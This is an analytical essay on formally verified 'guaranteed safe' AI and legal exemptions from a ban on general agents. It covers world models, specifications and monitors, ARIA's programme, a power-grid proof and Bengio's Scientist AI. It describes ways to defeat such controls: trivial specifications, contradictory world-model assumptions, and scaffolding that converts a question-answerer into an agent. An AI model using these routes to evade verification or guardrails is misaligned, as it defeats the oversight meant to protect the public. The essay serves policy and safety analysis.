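Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe what a proof of safety needs. A "guaranteed safe" system comes with three things:

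- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states in the terms of that model which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The strongest evidence is a proof that the system never breaks the specification. Weaker evidence puts an upper limit on the probability that it will. Neither requires anyone to understand how the AI works inside or how its developers made it, which helps because engineers can't interpret most neural networks.

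Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part. For world models, level 0 means having none, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and level 3 is a simulator that human experts have fully audited. Higher levels include models derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Only the top three levels give a strong guarantee, and ordinary safety testing falls well below them.

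### A proof about a power grid

In Britain, mains current alternates 50 times a second, and regulations normally require the frequency to stay within 0.5 hertz of that. The frequency falls when customers draw more power than generators supply, and rises when they draw less. The power-grid controller corrects these deviations.

Take a much simplified grid whose frequency is x hertz away from 50. The world model is one line:

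x_next = 0.8x + d

At each step the controller removes a fifth of the deviation x, while customers and generators disturb the frequency by d. The engineers assume that d is never more than 0.05 in either direction. The specification requires x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. If x starts inside those limits, the next deviation is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.45 in either direction, which is still within them. The same argument applies to every later step, so the frequency never leaves the limits.

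A real grid has thousands of such quantities, and a neural network chooses the commands. Ammann warns in *Safeguarded AI* that a direct proof may then be infeasible. Engineers can instead look for a certificate, a function that measures how close the grid is to an unsafe state and that the controller keeps below a set limit. Finding a certificate is hard, but an AI can do it, and a small trusted program can check the result. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that a certificate proves the specification holds on the model.

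The grid can depart from the model. If a power station fails and d reaches 0.3, the next deviation could be 0.7, and the proof no longer applies. On 9 August 2019, a lightning strike in England led to the loss of a wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators almost at once. The operator's reserves did not cover a loss that large, so the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and about a million customers lost power. A proof that assumed smaller losses would still have been valid, but it would not have covered this event.

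Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that watches for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup controller that can bring the system to a safe state, since nobody can simply switch off a grid. They also suggest approving a system for a fixed period. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps stays safe with probability at least

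(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the controller acts ten times a minute and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability is 98.6% for a day but only 0.5% for a year. These are minimums, and the actual probabilities would be higher because most errors in the model would not cause a blackout. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about two in a billion. Daily renewal improves the yearly figure only if someone compares the model with what the grid did and corrects it.

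### A British programme changes direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple started the programme in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper" that first checks a proof. Ammann, who now leads it, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

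ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building tools for writing and checking proofs. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said the programme would probably have selected no teams for the training work, because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the needed abilities. The programme is starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces eight projects, worth £22 million in total, to test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices.

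Ammann hopes to reach power grids, among other fields, as the tools mature. There is demand for safety guarantees, since the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex safeguarded AI agents for grid edge flexibility* reports that a lack of them keeps grid companies from adopting one promising kind of AI control. For now, the programme's proofs will mostly concern ordinary software, which a ban on general agents would not affect.

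### How a trivial specification could satisfy the law

A careless exemption might cover any AI system "with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal safety specification". The company running the leading model as an agent could then write a specification that only limits each command the agent sends to 10,000 characters. A few lines of scaffolding would cut off longer commands, and a proof checker would confirm that the limit holds. The agent would be exempt, but it could still break into a network using short commands.

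The company could also cheat through the world model. If it assumes there that users only set harmless goals and that the agent only pursues those goals, it follows trivially that the agent is harmless. If two of the assumptions contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them, including "this system is safe".

The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues offers some protection. It requires the specification to express society's limits on risk and the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification. But which effects are relevant depends on the specification. If it concerns only the length of commands, the world model has to cover hardly any effects.

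Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved. Readers used to assume that a researcher who had spent years on a proof had proved something meaningful, because the researcher's reputation depended on it. That assumption no longer holds now that AI writes proofs in far greater volume, but a statute that exempts "verified systems" would still rely on it.

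### A draft exemption

A more careful exemption might read:

> (1) A system is exempt in a stated use if an accredited laboratory has checked a proof that the system meets the regulator's published safety specification for that use. (2) The specification must limit every serious harm the system could cause with the access it has, including harm through people and other software. (3) The proof must list its assumptions about the world. Independent experts must audit these assumptions and test them against records the developer did not use. (4) The operator must monitor the assumptions and switch to a proven backup when any assumption fails. (5) The exemption ends after twelve months, or when the system or its surroundings change in a way the proof does not cover, unless the developer proves the affected parts again. (6) Any lawful AI system may write the design, the code or the proof, but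 the exemption does not extend to that AI system.

Under paragraph 1, the regulator chooses the specification. Engineers should not choose it alone, as the grid controller example shows. Their proof covers voltage and frequency, and a controller can hold both steady by disconnecting customers, as grid operators do in emergencies. A controller that blacked out the same town every evening could therefore satisfy the proof. The regulator would have to limit disconnections and decide whether a hospital or a factory keeps its power longer. Ammann treats such choices as an open problem, because the people a specification affects need to see it as legitimate.

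The second paragraph is manageable for a controller that can reach only generators and switches, but an agent with a web browser can reach most of the world's computers. Programmers can study a program and prove that it resists certain attacks, but to prove that it will never attack anything else, they would need a model of everything else.

The audited world model that paragraph 3 requires can cover a range of possible human behaviour without having to predict what each person will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying that range and proving that the system is safe for all of it. For the grid, the range would include any pattern of demand up to a stated maximum. If the range is too wide, no controller can be proved safe.

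Under paragraph 5, someone has to check the certificate again if the developer retrains the neural network. The paragraph also applies when the software stays the same. For example, connecting a large wind farm changes the largest possible disturbance but not the controller's code. Engineers who build a proof from separate parts can redo only the parts that the wind farm affects.

Paragraph 6 lets a general model design the controller, since a sound proof is equally good whoever wrote it. But under a ban, the designer might be illegal. Developers could use an older model that the law still permits, or train a specialist on mathematics and computer science alone, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, so that it knows little about the outside world. A general model that rewrites the controller every few minutes as conditions change is a harder case. Even if a laboratory's software checked each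 version automatically, the general model would in effect be running the grid. The law should count it as part of the system unless people approve each new design.

### Whether proofs reach the physical world

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that mathematicians can prove things about symbols but not about the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain bugs, but it did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

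Dickson's other main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. To prove that a new sequence can't harm anyone, somebody would have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 simulated minutes. A commenter replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had also proposed something narrower, a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That is much more practical, since the machine's software could compare each order with the list. But the guarantee doesn't cover pathogens missing from the list.

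Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection in several ways. A world model can include its own uncertainty, with a correspondingly weaker guarantee. Every other safety method also rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This last reply is weaker because a capable agent can correct its plan as it goes, so its success doesn't show that anyone could write an accurate model beforehand, let alone one that an auditor could read.

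Some researchers would let the system learn its world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models with measurable error, which the system refines as it works and uses to detect departures from the specification. For a statute, this raises the problem of updates again, because the system soon changes the model that the experts audited. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) cautions that accurate predictions alone don't make such a system safe and that errors can persist through updates.

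Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the system they are using is the one in the proof. An inspector can compare a file installed on a customer's computer with the proved one. But a customer using a chatbot on a distant server must rely on the company's word, so the regulator would need access to the server.

Dickson concludes that proofs won't protect anyone from the most serious AI threats in the near term. That is a strong objection to relying on proofs to make general AI safe, but a weaker one to exempting verified systems from a ban, because a developer who can't prove a system safe doesn't get the exemption. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, objects that verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI. An effective ban would remove that competition, but it would also remove the benefits that made the general systems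 competitive.

### Cheaper proofs and the choice of specification

Formal proofs are no longer limited to short programs and simple properties, as Aguirre believed they were. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working on the compiled code that computers run. Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof about the encryption in the messaging app Signal. That proof covered a small test program for one-to-one messages, not the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

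A 2005 rule of thumb says that turning one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook into a form that a computer can check takes 40 hours. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* assumes that research is 20 times harder, which gives 132,800 hours for a 166-page OpenAI paper. OpenAI converted the paper in 17 hours. Comparing the two figures directly exaggerates the saving, because the first counts human labour and the second counts elapsed time with many computers running. Even so, a job that would have occupied a large team for years now takes less than a day.

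Proofs that take little work to produce make paragraph 5 of the draft much less of a burden, since a company could redo a proof after every update. They don't help the regulator decide what the company should prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) reports that agents can prove specifications that nobody wanted, although repeated criticism and revision produced good specifications.

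Verifying that an AI is safe requires an agreed statement of what "safe" means. AI agents finished a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a separate program confirmed they had proved the right statement. This check was possible because mathematicians had already put an agreed version of the theorem in a public library. There is no agreed statement of what it means for an AI to do no serious harm. AI can help people write one, for example by finding cases in which two draft specifications give different results, but someone still has to decide which result is right.

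### What makes a system narrow

The EU's AI Act has no general definition of narrow AI. Its rules on general-purpose models leave out any model without "significant generality". The Act uses the word "narrow" in its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. A system that performs only a "narrow procedural task", like sorting documents into categories or spotting duplicate applications, can avoid the high-risk label, but only if it also poses no significant risk.

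The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) draws a similar line between AI that serves many purposes and conventional tools that perform a specific task. Systems that fall between the two are harder to classify. For example, a model that only writes software can produce an accounting program, a computer worm or the scaffolding for another AI. A regulator could publish a list of task families, but "driving on public roads" would be a far safer entry than "software" or "scientific research".

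Narrow models in biology can be dangerous too. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a model that proposed new medicines and penalized them for predicted toxicity. When the researchers rewarded toxicity instead, as an experiment, the model proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX and others that it predicted to be deadlier. The researchers made none of them. In 2025, King and colleagues used models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't harm people. The models' developers had left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the original training data, but somebody else could add them.

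Neither kind of model is a general agent, so a ban on general agents need not cover them. The exemption should say that it lifts only this ban and leaves other controls in place. Those controls could include a separate list of dangerous fields, like the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A narrow product can also contain a general model. A company could sell a tax adviser that is the leading model with an instruction to discuss only tax. Removing the instruction would restore the full model. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so the original developer keeps its duties when another company puts the model inside a tax product.

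The driverless car could have the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that developers are considering using language models to talk to passengers. If the carmaker used a general model for this, the car's legal status might depend on its voice assistant. The exemption could require an inspector to test each trained part separately, without its standing instructions, and after any change that is quick and cheap enough to count under the sample anti-evasion clause. The carmaker would then have to use a small speech model. This test would also exclude the security firm's flaw-finding model if the firm had fine-tuned it from a general model, because it would probably keep much of that model's breadth.

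The table applies the two exemptions to the test systems.

| Test system | Exempt as verified | Exempt as narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | No, because nobody can prove how people will use the shapes | Yes, but rules on dangerous biology may apply |
| Driverless car | Not for a whole city, though a proof could cover some driving situations | Yes, if it carries no general model |
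| Leading model without tools | No | No |
| Same model as an agent | No | No |
| Team of a thousand copies | No | No |
| Power-grid controller | Yes, with limits on disconnections, a monitor and a backup | Yes |

The only system that qualifies as verified also qualifies as narrow, so the verification exemption would add little to a ban that already covers only general systems. It would be more useful in a law without a generality requirement, such as MIRI's treaty, where it would give an official a firmer basis than opinion for deciding whether a large grid model is "safe."

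### A general system that only answers questions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system that fits neither exemption in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories about the available data and judge how probable each theory is. Another would answer questions by combining the theories:

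P(answer) = sum over theories T of P(T given the data) × P(answer if T is true)

Suppose someone asks whether a new drug will harm patients. One theory, which is 70% likely to be right, implies a 1% risk, and another, which is 30% likely, implies a 20% risk. Weighted by probability, the combined risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 6.7%. An ordinary model might confidently state only the likelier theory. The Scientist AI would have no goals of its own that could bias its answer. Bengio and colleagues want to use it for research and as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

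A working Scientist AI would be as general as the leading model, so it could not count as narrow. It could not easily count as verified either, because a specification would have to cover whatever people did with its answers. Under Aguirre's test, it would be strong in generality and intelligence but weak in autonomy, as long as nobody could easily make it more autonomous. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban it even without autonomy if it outperformed people in most domains.

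The proposal is also easy to undo. With ordinary scaffolding, a programmer could repeatedly ask the system which command would most probably achieve a goal, and run each command it gives. That would turn the Scientist AI into an agent even if training had given it no goals. The guardrail also poses a difficulty, because it needs an agent to guard and a ban would already have prohibited the most capable ones.

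A legislature that wanted to allow a Scientist AI would need a third exemption, for general systems that only answer questions. The developer would have to keep the weights secret and watch for customers who feed the system's answers back into it in a loop. An inspector could check that the developer does both. But a customer who ran the loop by hand, typing each command, would look much like a scientist asking follow-up questions.
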